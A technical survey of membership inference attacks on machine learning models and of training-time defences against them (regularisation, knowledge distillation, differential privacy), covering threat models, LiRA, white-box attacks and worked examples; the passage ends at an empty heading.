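# Comparing training-time defences against membership inference: regularisation, knowledge distillation and differential privacy

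## What membership inference is and how training can guard against it

Membership inference is an attack that tries to determine whether a particular record, such as a photograph or a hospital file, was in a machine learning model's training set. The attacker has the record and some access to the trained model. Records in the training set are called members, and all others are called non-members. The idea came from genomics, where researchers used published statistics about a dataset to infer whether one person's genome was in it, according to *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021). *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) first applied the idea to machine learning. Its attacks on classifiers that Google's and Amazon's cloud services had trained on retail transactions reached a median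 accuracy of 94% for Google's models and 74% for Amazon's, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Membership inference does harm when it reveals something that the members of a training set have in common. For example, if a hospital trains a model to choose the dose of a medicine using only the records of patients with one disease, an attacker who has a copy of someone's record and learns that it was in the training set also learns that this person has the disease. Shokri and colleagues distinguish this from a looser sense of "privacy breach", in which a model links a visible trait to a genetic condition and anyone can then apply that link to other people, including those whose data the model's makers never had. No useful model can avoid that kind of inference. Membership inference concerns only what a model reveals about its members beyond what it reveals about everybody else.

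Auditors use membership inference as a general test of leakage, partly because it tries to determine only whether a record was in the training data. Attribute inference tries to fill in a missing field of a record, and data extraction tries to reproduce the whole record. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) calls membership inference the most general form of data leakage. For attribute inference, *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) proved this by showing how to turn a successful attribute attack into a membership attack, so a model that defeats every membership attack defeats attribute inference too. Membership inference is also convenient, because an auditor can attack a model as it stands. Planting canaries (records inserted to stand in for the most vulnerable ones) requires changing the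 training run, which *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) gives as the reason membership inference is the most common audit.

In *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), the French data protection authority, CNIL, lists membership inference among the tests that can support a claim that a model trained on personal data falls outside the European Union's data protection law. For a model to fall outside the law, the likelihood of recovering people's data from it must be insignificant. CNIL adds that resistance to one kind of attack does not establish resistance to another. It is also building a shared software library for these tests with three partners, as it announced in *PANAME* (2025).

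### The membership game

Researchers define the attack as a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker, who guesses. Details vary from paper to paper, but the game usually runs like this:

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from some population of records.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the target record comes from the training set. On tails, it is a fresh record from the same population.
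3. The challenger trains a model on the training set.
4. The attacker receives the target record, its correct label and access to the model. In most versions the attacker can also draw further records from the population.
5. The attacker guesses how the coin fell.

Since members and non-members come from the same population, the record alone gives no clue, and any success above 50% must come from the model. If an evaluation takes its non-members from a different source, an attacker can score well just by telling the two sources apart. Yeom and colleagues measure success as *advantage*, which is twice the probability of a right guess, minus one. An attacker who is right half the time has an advantage of 0, one who is right 60% of the time has 0.2, and a perfect attacker has 1.

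A second version fixes the target record beforehand, and a coin flip decides whether the challenger adds it to the training set. Repeating this over many training runs measures how exposed that one record is, while the version above averages over all records. The two results can differ a good deal because outliers can face a much higher risk than the average user, as Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) point out in *SoK*. They add that the harshest test lets the attacker choose the record. With a worst-case record and a worst-case training set, the game comes close to the definition of differential privacy. According to *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021), this is why auditors of differentially private algorithms rely on it.

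### Why models leak

What gives members away is mostly the loss, a number for how badly the model does on a record. A classifier returns a probability for each class, and its *confidence* in a class is that probability. For a record $x$ whose correct label is $y$, the usual loss is

$$\ell(f(x), y) = -\log f(x)_y$$

where $f(x)_y$ is the model's confidence in the correct class. A confidence of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, a confidence of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a confidence of 0.1 gives 2.3. Training is the business of lowering this number, averaged over the training set. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, takes a small batch of records, computes which change to the model's weights would reduce the loss on them, moves the weights a little in that direction and goes on to the next batch. So training pushes down the loss on members directly. The loss on a non-member falls only in so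 far as that record resembles the members.

A model is *overfitted* when it performs much better on its training set than on new test data. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, trained a network of about 770,000 parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 99.97% of its training images correctly and 87.91% of the test images. An attacker who called every correctly classified image a member would have an advantage equal to that gap, about 12 percentage points. Attacks that used the network's full probabilities had an advantage of 22 points. A network of 11 million parameters had a wider gap (99.26% against 82.79%), and the attacker's advantage was 28 points.

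Overfitting is enough to make a model leak membership, but Yeom and colleagues proved that it isn't necessary. They designed a training algorithm whose models revealed membership but predicted almost as well on new data as normally trained models. This shows only that leakage without overfitting is possible, since nobody trains that way by accident. For ordinary training, evidence about individual records is more informative.

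Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, so that each image was in some training sets and missing from others, and compared the loss on that image in the two cases. For some images the two sets of losses largely overlap. A typical picture of a ship, for example, has thousands of others like it, so a model learns to classify it whether or not it was in the training set. For unusual images the losses can lie far apart. Khalil and colleagues found that the images an attacker could pick out most reliably were at the edges of their classes, such as a cat behind a red net or a tiny bird in a wide blue sky. CNIL gives an example involving people, in which a network learns to recognise domestic appliances from the energy use of a group of households. If only a few of those households have a particular appliance, the network may be noticeably more confident on them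 than on other homes that own it, and that difference reveals who took part.

Some of this leakage may be unavoidable if a model is to be accurate. Vitaly Feldman's work, which Carlini and colleagues cite, suggests that a model may have to memorise some records to predict as well as possible, particularly when there are only one or two examples of a rare kind of case. If that is right, a defence that protects unusual records will tend to make the model less accurate on unusual cases.

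### Scoring an attack

The simplest attack, also from Yeom and colleagues, calls a record a member if its loss is below some threshold. The attack's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members it correctly flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it wrongly flags. Advantage is TPR minus FPR. Raising the threshold raises both rates, and the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR over every possible threshold. Random guessing gives a diagonal line, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.5. A perfect attack has an AUC of 1.

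The part of the curve where the FPR is very low matters most for privacy. If 100 of a town's 10,000 people are in the training set, an attack with a TPR of 1% and an FPR of 0.1% flags one member and about ten non-members, so even at that FPR most of the people it flags are not in the training set. At an FPR of 10% it would wrongly flag 990 people, and being flagged would be weak evidence of membership.

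Carlini and colleagues applied the loss attack to a CIFAR-10 model with 92% test accuracy. On an even mix of members and non-members, the attack was right 60% of the time, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% its true positive rate was 0%. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, the most likely to be members according to the attack, it was right only 48% of the time, because many non-members are easy images and also have a low loss. The attack was reliable only for the 1% of images with the highest loss, all of which were non-members. A single threshold for every record cannot distinguish easy records from those in the training set. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) avoids this problem by setting a separate test for each record.

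The training–test gap is also a poor guide to attack success at low FPR. When Carlini and colleagues ran LiRA on several datasets, its average success rose with the gap. All their models had perfect training accuracy, yet at low FPR the CIFAR-10 models, with 90% test accuracy, were easier to attack than the models for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, with 65%. A defence that narrows the gap may therefore lower an attack's average success while leaving the most exposed records just as vulnerable.

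### Changing the training

Some defences act only after training. MemGuard, for example, perturbs a model's confidence scores to mislead the attacker, and some services show only the few most likely classes. These defences leave the weights unchanged, including whatever the model memorised, so they serve here only as a contrast to the three families of methods that change training.

Regularisation, which covers any measure against overfitting, limits how closely training can fit individual records. Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, dropout switches off a random part of the network at each step, early stopping ends training before the gap between training and test performance grows large, and data augmentation supplies altered copies of the records, such as shifted or rotated images. Developers already use all of these to improve accuracy, so trying them as defences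 takes little extra work. They are *empirical* defences, meaning that the evidence for their privacy benefit comes from tests against known attacks, and no theorem limits what a better attack could reveal.

Knowledge distillation trains the released model on another model's predictions instead of the original labels. In the basic arrangement, the developer trains a teacher model on the private records, collects its predictions on a set of inputs, trains a student model on those predictions and releases only the student. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes variants with several teachers, or with softened or masked predictions, which are meant to curb the overconfidence that reveals which records were in the training data. Information about a private record can reach the student only through the teacher's predictions, which limits leakage but doesn't rule it out. Distillation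 is also an empirical defence unless the developer adds a method with a proven privacy guarantee.

Differential privacy changes the training algorithm so that one record can shift the distribution of possible results only slightly. The usual method, DP-SGD, clips each record's gradient and adds noise to the training steps. The definition itself mentions no particular method. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and a randomised training algorithm $M$. Then $M$ is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

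$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

For any kind of model you specify, adding the record can make training at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely to produce it, plus a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ give a tighter limit. A published ε needs to come with a definition of "differ in one record", because some papers, including *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), define it as adding or removing a record, while others, including Yeom and colleagues' paper, define it as replacing one record with another. The same algorithm generally has a larger ε under replacement.

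To apply this to the membership game, let $S$ be the set of models on which the attacker would answer "member". The left-hand side is the attacker's TPR, the probability on the right is the FPR, and the definition becomes TPR ≤ $e^{\varepsilon}$ × FPR + δ. This holds for any attacker, whatever else the attacker knows. As Aerni and colleagues stress, these rates are taken over repeated training runs with one fixed record and one fixed dataset, so the limit covers the most exposed record as well as the typical one. With ε = 1 and an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR can be at most about 0.27%, plus δ. With ε = 8 and the same FPR, the limit is 298%, which does not restrict the TPR.

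## Deciding what the attacker can see: outputs, labels or the whole model

A defence can work against one attacker and fail against another. For example, if a developer removes the confidence scores from a model's outputs, an attacker with the weights can recompute them. Anyone comparing defences therefore has to decide first what the attacker can see, then test every defence against that same attacker.

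### Levels of access

Most published evaluations use one of four levels:

1. With label-only access, the attacker can query the model but sees only the predicted class.
2. With black-box access to probabilities, the attacker sees the model's confidence in each class, or at least its loss on the correct one.
3. With white-box access, the attacker holds the final weights and can compute activations (the values inside the network) and gradients for any record.
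4. With access to training, the attacker also sees the weights or the gradients at every step.

Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and read off its probabilities and labels, so each level of access includes those above it in the list. Extra access can't hurt the attacker, but researchers disagree about how much it helps.

Federated learning gives both the central server and the participating parties access to the training process. Several parties, such as hospitals, train one model without pooling their records. Each party computes an update to the weights from its own data and sends it to the server, which combines the updates and returns the result. The server receives every party's updates in every round, and each party can see how the combined weights change between rounds. An attacker who has copies of a model from before and after it was fine-tuned on new data has a weaker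 form of this access.

The term "black-box" is ambiguous in work on DP-SGD. The privacy proof for DP-SGD covers an attacker who sees every noisy gradient step, and researchers in that field tend to reserve "white-box" for this attacker. As Aerni and colleagues note, they often call an attacker who sees only the final model "black-box", even though that attacker may have the model's weights. Two papers can therefore both report black-box leakage when one attacker could only query a service and the other had the whole model.

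### What else the attacker may know

The strongest black-box attacks, including LiRA, train shadow models, so they depend on how well the attacker can imitate the target's training. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025) note in *ImpMIA* that such attacks assume that the attacker knows the training settings (learning rate, optimiser, number of passes over the data), that the non-members come from the same population as the members, and that the attacker knows what share of the candidate records are members. When the researchers removed these assumptions in tests on three image collections, the attacks became much weaker.

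When comparing defences, it makes sense to assume that the attacker knows the training settings. These leak through papers, code and former employees, and a defence that works only while the learning rate stays secret offers little protection. For the same reason, the comparison should assume that the attacker knows which defence the developer used. Some researchers reasonably argue that developers who train on sensitive data seldom publish their training settings, so standard evaluations overstate the risk from an outsider.

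Papers differ most in how much they assume the attacker knows about the other training records. Some assume the attacker knows only the population the records came from. Differential privacy guards against an attacker who knows every training record except the target. *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) describes a continuum between these two cases. A company that supplied part of a shared dataset would fall somewhere in the middle.

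### The argument that outputs are enough

Sablayrolles and colleagues also gave the best-known argument that an attacker who can see the loss gains nothing from the weights. It starts from an assumption about where training ends up. Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the candidate records, let $m_i$ be 1 if record $z_i$ was in the training set and 0 if it wasn't, and let $\theta$ be the weights. Training is random, and they assume that it produces the weights $\theta$ with probability

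$$\Pr[\theta \mid z_1,\dots,z_n, m_1,\dots,m_n] \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\,\ell(\theta, z_i)\Big)$$

This is a Boltzmann distribution. Weights with a lower total loss on the training set are more likely, and the temperature $T$ controls by how much. When $T$ is low, training nearly always ends close to the lowest possible loss, and the result varies more from run to run as $T$ rises.

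The attacker wants to know whether $z_1$ was a member. By Bayes' rule, the answer depends on a ratio: how likely these weights are if $z_1$ was in the training set, divided by how likely they are if it wasn't. This step holds for any training algorithm. The assumption then does its work, because the exponential of a sum is a product with one factor for each record. The factors for all the other records appear both above and below the line, and they cancel. What remains, after taking logarithms, is

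$$s = \frac{\tau(z_1) - \ell(\theta, z_1)}{T}$$

where

$$\tau(z_1) = -T \log \int e^{-\ell(t,z_1)/T}\,p(t)\,dt$$

and $p$ is the distribution of the weights that training would produce from the other records alone. So $\tau(z_1)$ is roughly the usual loss on $z_1$ of models that never trained on it. If half of the candidates are members, the probability that $z_1$ is one of them is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, averaged over the possible sets of other members. Suppose that $\tau$ is 0.5, the released model's loss on the record is 0.1 and $T$ is 0.2. Then $s$ is 2, and the record is a member with a probability of about 88%.

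This formula depends on the released weights only through the loss on $z_1$, so an attacker who can compute that loss from the model's output gains nothing more from seeing the weights. The threshold $\tau$ doesn't depend on the released model, and the attacker can estimate it from shadow models. Using one threshold for every record gives the simple loss attack of Yeom and colleagues. Using a separate threshold for each record gives a stronger attack, and LiRA uses the same idea.

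The theorem doesn't cover label-only access, since a label does not reveal the loss. It has been very influential within its scope. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still gives the dominance of the loss as a reason to test only black-box attacks, and *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) says white-box access brings only occasional, marginal gains.

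### Why ordinary training breaks the assumption

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, object that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does not produce a Boltzmann distribution. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics does, by adding calibrated noise at every step and shrinking the steps towards zero. Ordinary SGD takes a limited number of steps, often large ones, and its randomness comes from the choice of records in each batch. They used earlier mathematical work on SGD with finite steps to work out which weights it tends to reach near a minimum of the loss. The probability of reaching particular weights depends on the loss, the distance to the minimum, the gradient and the curvature around the minimum. The ratio in Bayes' rule then no longer reduces to the loss on one record, and the best possible attack needs the weights.

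Their formula leads directly to an attack, the inverse-Hessian attack. Let $w$ be the released weights, $\lambda$ the learning rate, $\mu$ the momentum (the share of each step that carries over into the next) and $\alpha$ the strength of weight decay. The Hessian $H$ is a table of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves in each direction. Close to a minimum, multiplying a gradient by $H^{-1}$ turns it into a displacement, which tells the attacker how far the weights are from the point where that gradient would vanish. The attack uses two such quantities:

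$$u = H^{-1}\nabla L_0(w), \qquad v = H^{-1}\nabla \ell(w, z_1)$$

Here $L_0$ is the average loss on all the other training records. So $u$ is the displacement of the released weights from the place where training on the other records alone would settle, and $v$ describes how the target record would shift that place. The score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\ell(w,z_1)}{1+\mu} - \sum_{k=1}^{4}\frac{I_k}{\lambda}$$

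and when weight decay is weak, its four extra terms are approximately:

- $I_1 \approx \frac{1}{n}\lVert v\rVert^2$, the size of the record's influence on the weights.
- $I_2 \approx 2\,u^\top v$, which measures whether the record's influence lines up with the actual displacement of the weights.
- $I_3 \approx \frac{\alpha}{n}\,v^\top H^{-1} v$, a correction to $I_1$ for weight decay.
- $I_4 \approx 2\alpha\,u^\top H^{-1} v$, the matching correction to $I_2$.

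Up to a factor of $n$, $I_1 + I_2$ is the squared distance from the released weights to the minimum with the target record in the training set, minus the squared distance to the minimum without it. The score subtracts this sum, so it rises when the weights lie closer to the minimum with the record. The sign of the loss term is unexpected, since members normally have a low loss, but Suri and colleagues give a rough argument that the score as a whole still falls as the loss rises.

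They checked which terms matter on a reduced version of Purchase-100, a collection of shopping records with 600 features and 100 classes. At an FPR of 0.1%, $I_1$ alone had a TPR of 0.09%, which is no better than guessing, and $I_2$ alone reached 0.70%. Together they reached 16.65%, and adding the loss raised this to 19.00%. The two weight-decay terms brought it to 19.09%. Most of the attack's power comes from comparing the two distances.

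The derivation assumes that the loss is roughly quadratic around the minimum, that training has settled down, and that the training loss at the minimum isn't zero. It also assumes that removing the target record leaves the curvature and the minimum loss unchanged, which Suri and colleagues expect to hold unless the record is an outlier. Outliers are usually the most exposed records, so the theory is least reliable for the records that matter most in a privacy evaluation.

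### How much the inverse-Hessian attack gains

Suri and colleagues trained 128 small models per dataset, each on a random half of the data, and compared their attack with LiRA. In the table, MNIST-Odd is the task of telling odd handwritten digits from even ones, and FashionMNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | AUC, LiRA | AUC, inverse-Hessian | TPR at 0.1% FPR, LiRA | TPR at 0.1% FPR, inverse-Hessian |
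|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 0.644 | 0.703 | 0.98% | 7.52% |
| MNIST-Odd | 0.568 | 0.542 | 0.63% | 0.51% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.578 | 0.594 | 0.63% | 0.89% |

The gain is large on Purchase-100 and slight on FashionMNIST. On MNIST-Odd, LiRA did slightly better than the attack, even though Suri and colleagues chose that dataset because a one-layer model with a squared-error loss should satisfy the quadratic assumption well. The attack's strength on Purchase-100 therefore evidently doesn't come from fitting the assumptions.

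The attacker also needs far more knowledge than in LiRA, because computing $u$ requires all the other training records. On the reduced Purchase-100, an attacker with every other record reached a TPR of 19.09% at an FPR of 0.1%. With a random 90% of those records the TPR fell to 4.17%, and with 20% it was 0.11%. Suri and colleagues therefore present the attack as a tool for auditors, who can obtain the training set.

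The extra records, rather than the weights, might therefore explain the gain. The researchers tested this with two black-box attacks that also had access to all the other records. These had AUCs of 0.737 and 0.633, compared with 0.791 for the inverse-Hessian attack, and the researchers concluded that most of the advantage comes from the weights. But LiRA reached 0.767 without access to the other records, which weakens the control. An attack with more information should do at least as well, so neither of the two attacks used the extra records well. A better black-box attack might close part of the gap.

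The other obstacle is the size of the Hessian. The network for Purchase-100 had about 22,500 weights, so its Hessian has around 500 million entries. For a network with 11 million weights, the Hessian would take up hundreds of terabytes. Approximations avoid storing it, and on the small networks they made the attack almost no weaker, but they took 85 seconds per record. On a network with four layers instead of two, the approximate attack's TPR fell to 0.16%, against 9.09% for LiRA. It rose to 12.12% only after Suri and colleagues increased the damping, a constant that makes the Hessian safe to invert, and they know of no way to choose that constant in advance.

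For a small model, the method does have practical advantages. It needs no shadow models, so the developer doesn't have to hold back data to train them, and auditing 1,000 records took about one hour instead of three. It also identifies different members from LiRA. With both attacks set to an FPR of about 30%, they caught similar numbers of members but gave the same answer on only 44% of the members, so an auditor who runs only LiRA may miss exposed records.

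### Gradients and internal features

Researchers had built white-box attacks well before this dispute. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) first extended a black-box attack by giving it the network's activations as well as its output. This worked no better than using the output alone, because the early layers pick up simple features that all images share and the last layers carry much the same information as the output.

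An attacker with the whole model can also use gradients. SGD adjusts the weights until the gradient of the loss on the training records is close to zero. Non-members aren't used in training, so their gradients tend to stay larger. A gradient also has one entry for every weight, often millions in all, so members and non-members can differ in many places. One such attack computes the gradients, activations, output and loss for a record, handles each layer separately, and passes everything to a neural network that estimates the probability of membership. In the main version, the attacker trains this network on records already known to be members or non-members. Another version needs no known members and sorts the records into two clusters.

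Nasr and colleagues tested the attack on a public network that classified 82% of test images correctly on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The white-box attack was right 74.3% of the time and the black-box attack 54.5%. This gap probably overstates how much the weights contribute, because the black-box attack was weak and the white-box attacker already knew part of the training set. If the network fitted its training images almost perfectly, as such networks usually do, an attacker who simply called every correctly classified image a member would be right about 59% of the time. According to Suri and colleagues, LiRA, a later attack that uses only outputs, outperforms this white-box attack.

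The federated results are harder to dismiss because the attacker sees information that no final model contains. On the same task, a participant who saw only the combined updates reached an accuracy of 72.2%, and the central server, which sees each party's updates separately, reached 79.2%. Either can also interfere with training by changing the shared weights to raise the loss on a target record. If the record belongs to another party, that party's next round of training sharply lowers the loss again, which reveals that the record was used in training. This raised accuracy to 76.7% for the participant and 82.1% for the server. A server that also isolated its victim from the other parties reached 87.3%.

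Leino and Fredrikson (2019), in *Stolen Memories*, set out to attack a model through its weights without knowing any of its training data. Their idea is that a network picks up accidental features of its training set and that the weights show this even when the predictions look normal. In one of their examples, a face-recognition network was trained on a photograph of Tony Blair against a bright pink background. The network relied on the background in that photograph, but on his face in other pictures of him.

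For a model with a single layer, the attacker trains a substitute on similar data and subtracts its weights from the target's. The differences indicate which features were more or less common in the target's training set than in the population, and a record with the over-represented features gets a high membership score. In a deep network, the internal features of two separately trained models don't correspond, so the attacker reuses the target's own lower layers to compute the features and retrains only the layers after them. A small model then combines the results from all the layers.

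The white-box attack helped most where the outputs revealed least. On a handwritten-digit network with a generalisation gap of only 1.1 percentage points, a black-box shadow-model attack was right 50.6% of the time and the white-box attack 57.5%. When the attacker flagged only the most confident cases, at least 75% of the flagged records were members. On a heavily overfitted CIFAR-10 network, access to the weights raised accuracy only from 68.4% to 70.9%. On a large set of census records, the black-box attack was slightly better. Like the experiments of Nasr and colleagues, these came before LiRA and provide little evidence about very low false positive rates, but they show that a small generalisation gap doesn't rule out confident identifications.

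Leino and Fredrikson also tested dropout. In most cases it hardly lowered the accuracy of their attack, although it raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62.1% to 66.4%. They still thought it worth using because it improves the model and offers modest protection. They point out that defences that act only on the output offer no protection once the attacker has the weights. The same applies to model stacking, in which a third model combines the predictions of two others, since releasing the weights releases all three models.

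### When the output comes from a different loss

The clearest case for white-box testing involves a model trained in two stages. In self-supervised learning, the developer first trains an encoder without labels. The encoder is a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, and it learns to give similar numbers to two altered copies of the same image and different numbers to different images. The developer then freezes the encoder and uses the labels to train a simple classifier on top of it.

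Aerni and colleagues suspected that most of the memorisation happens in the encoder, while an ordinary attack uses only the classification loss, which trains the last layer. They therefore adapted LiRA to measure how similar the encoder's outputs are for two altered copies of the target image, averaged over six repetitions. Members should produce more similar outputs than non-members.

The attacks were tested on CIFAR-10 encoders trained with two popular methods, SimCLR and MoCo. For SimCLR, standard LiRA on the finished classifier had a TPR of 5.8% at an FPR of 0.1%. The adapted score raised this to 7.1% when the attacker could see only the classifier's outputs, and attacking the encoder directly tripled the standard LiRA rate. For MoCo, the TPRs at the same FPR were 2.0% for standard LiRA, 3.6% for the adapted black-box attack and 23.6% for the attack on the encoder.

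This result is consistent with the theorem of Sablayrolles and colleagues, by which the attacker needs the loss that training minimised. The encoder was trained to minimise the similarity loss, and an attacker can learn very little about that loss from the classifier's probabilities. The same problem could affect any defence that trains in several stages, including some forms of distillation. For ordinary supervised training, Aerni and colleagues consider it unknown whether white-box attacks can do better than the best black-box ones.

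### White-box attacks in 2025 and 2026

Golbari and colleagues offer the most distinctive recent attempt. Theory about networks that fit their training data perfectly shows that, for certain architectures, gradient descent drives the weights towards a weighted sum of gradients, one from each training record:

$$\theta = \sum_{i} c_i\, g_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the record's margin, the gap between the model's score for the correct class and its highest score for any other class. The attacker knows $\theta$ and can compute $g_i$ for every candidate record, so only the coefficients $c_i$ are unknown. The attack searches for the coefficients that best reconstruct the weights and flags records with large coefficients as members. It needs no shadow models and no knowledge of how the developer trained the model. In theory, records far from the boundary between classes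 get a coefficient of zero, so the attack should mostly find members near that boundary.

The attack by Golbari and colleagues beat other black-box and white-box attacks on three datasets when the attacker knew only the model's weights and had a pool of data that contained the training set. It stayed competitive when the pool held just 10% of the training set. They claim that it is the strongest attack in this setting, where shadow-model attacks are much weaker. They also say that earlier white-box attacks perform worse than the best black-box ones at very low false positive rates.

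*LeakBoost* (Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) starts from random noise and adjusts it until it produces the same internal activations as the candidate image, then runs an existing gradient-based test on the resulting picture. Its success depends heavily on the architecture. On CIFAR-10, at an FPR of 0.1%, it reached a TPR of 2.39% on a small vision transformer and 3.05% on AlexNet, an older convolutional network, while no rival exceeded 0.14% on either. On ResNet-18, a common modern network, its TPR was 0.08%, which is no better than chance. All the rivals were white-box attacks, and most were close to guessing at this FPR. Aerni and colleagues measured about 4% for LiRA on undefended CIFAR-10 models, so LeakBoost's best result gives no reason to replace LiRA, though the models were different.

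### Matching the access to the release

The level of access to test depends on what the developer releases. If a hosted service returns probabilities, the attacker has black-box access. If it returns only labels, the attacker has label-only access, but the developer should also test with probabilities, because a later version of the service may return them and the training defence should work without relying on the interface to hide them.

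A model should be evaluated with white-box access if people can download it, or if it runs on their phones or a customer's own computers. For an ordinary supervised classifier, LiRA is still the first attack to run, using probabilities computed from the weights before any masking. The evaluator should then attack any component that has its own training loss, as Aerni and colleagues did with the encoder. If the model is small and the auditor holds the full training set, the inverse-Hessian attack is worth adding. White-box evaluation may also be appropriate for a confidential model. Leino and Fredrikson point out that weights can leak in a security breach, and that a defender can assume a stronger attacker to get a more cautious estimate.

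Federated learning needs to be tested against an attacker who sees the model updates. The server and the participants see different information, so each needs a separate test. Publishing intermediate versions of a model reveals some of the same information as the updates. Attacks that use only the final model understate the risk in both cases.

With distillation, the evaluation must also specify which model's weights the attacker holds. White-box access normally means access to the student alone, which is the right assumption only if the teacher stays private. If the developer also offers the teacher as a service, or leaves it on a machine the attacker can reach, the evaluation has to include the teacher.

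## Choosing and adapting the attack

A weak attack makes almost any defence look good, so the choice of attack can decide the result of a comparison. Attacks differ mainly in what they compare a record's loss with. The simplest use one cutoff for every record, while the strongest estimate what each record's loss would be with and without that record in the training set. Some defences distort the model's outputs so that even a strong standard attack fails, although the model still leaks membership information. Evaluators then have to adapt the attack to the defence.

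### From one threshold to shadow models

The global threshold attack needs no shadow models and only one query per record, so it's a quick first check. But it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20% on Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model.

Shokri and colleagues introduced shadow models to replace the hand-picked cutoff with a learned one. The attacker trains several shadow models on random subsets of similar data, and so knows which records each one trained on. Another network then learns to predict membership from a record's class and a shadow model's output on that record. The attacker applies this network to the target model's outputs. The attacker doesn't have to guess which feature of the output reveals members, but the network still learns general rules, so it treats a typical ship and a very odd ship alike if their outputs look alike.

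Sablayrolles and colleagues gave each record its own threshold, about halfway between the average loss of shadow models that trained on the record and the average loss of those that didn't. LiRA also uses the spread of the losses. Carlini and colleagues compared the four attacks on CIFAR-10, with 256 shadow models for each attack that needs them:

| Attack | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Accuracy on an even mix |
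|---|---|---|
| Global threshold | 0.0% | 59.4% |
| Shadow models with a learned classifier | 0.3% | 59.6% |
| Threshold for each record | 1.7% | 56.3% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 63.8% |

The per-record threshold ranks last on accuracy, but at an FPR of 0.1% it identifies more than five times as many members as the learned classifier. Using a separate threshold for each class raised the AUC by about two points but did not improve detection at low FPR.

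### LiRA step by step

LiRA treats membership inference as a choice between two hypotheses: the target model trained on the record, or it didn't. A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the best test for any given FPR. It divides the probability of the observation under one hypothesis by its probability under the other and compares the ratio with a threshold. Nobody can compute the probability of a whole set of network weights, so LiRA uses a single number, the model's confidence in the correct class. The attack runs as follows:

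1. Train shadow models on random samples from the population, half of them with the target record (the IN models) and half without it (the OUT models).
2. Query each shadow model with the record and convert its confidence $p$ in the correct class into a score, $\phi = \log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$.
3. Fit one Gaussian (a bell curve) to the IN scores and another to the OUT scores. This gives two means, $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$, and two variances, $\sigma^2_{\text{in}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{out}}$.
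4. Query the target model with the record and compute its score $\phi_{\text{obs}}$ in the same way.
5. Divide the height of the IN curve at $\phi_{\text{obs}}$ by the height of the OUT curve, and call the record a member if the ratio is above a threshold:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}};\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}};\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

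The conversion in step 2 matters because confidences pile up near 0 and 1, where a bell curve doesn't fit them. The converted score is unbounded: a confidence of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. When $p$ is very close to 1, computers lose precision in $1-p$, so Carlini and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the other classes instead, which requires the model's full list of probabilities.

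Fitting curves also lets the attack work at very low false positive rates. An attacker could instead count how many OUT scores are higher than the target's, but with 256 shadow models they couldn't target an FPR below 1 in 256. A fitted curve avoids this limit because it extends beyond the observed scores. However, fitting a Gaussian assumes that the scores follow one, which isn't always true. In *Exponential-Family Membership Inference*, Brännvall (2026) tested this assumption on one CIFAR-100 network and found that 74% of the records had IN scores that clearly departed from a Gaussian. LiRA and its close relatives still beat the alternatives on that network, probably because most target scores fall in the middle of the curve, where the fit is good.

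### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an attacker has shadow-model scores for two records, and every variance is 1.

| | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of IN models | 6 | 8 |
| Mean score of OUT models | 3 | 7 |
| Target model's score | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Likelihood ratio | about 20 | about 0.37 |

With equal variances of 1, the ratio simplifies to

$$\Lambda = \exp\left(\frac{(\phi_{\text{obs}}-\mu_{\text{out}})^2 - (\phi_{\text{obs}}-\mu_{\text{in}})^2}{2}\right)$$

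For record A this gives $\exp((6.25 - 0.25)/2) = e^3$, or about 20. For record B it gives $\exp((0.25 - 2.25)/2) = e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. If half of the candidates are members, the probability of being a member is about 95% for record A and about 27% for record B.

A global threshold ranks records A and B in the wrong order. The target's confidence is 99.85% on B and 99.59% on A, so B has the lower loss and looks more like a member. But B is an easy record, and models that never trained on it usually score 7, which is higher than the target's score. A is harder, and a model that hadn't trained on it would be unlikely to score 5.5.

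### Online and offline attacks

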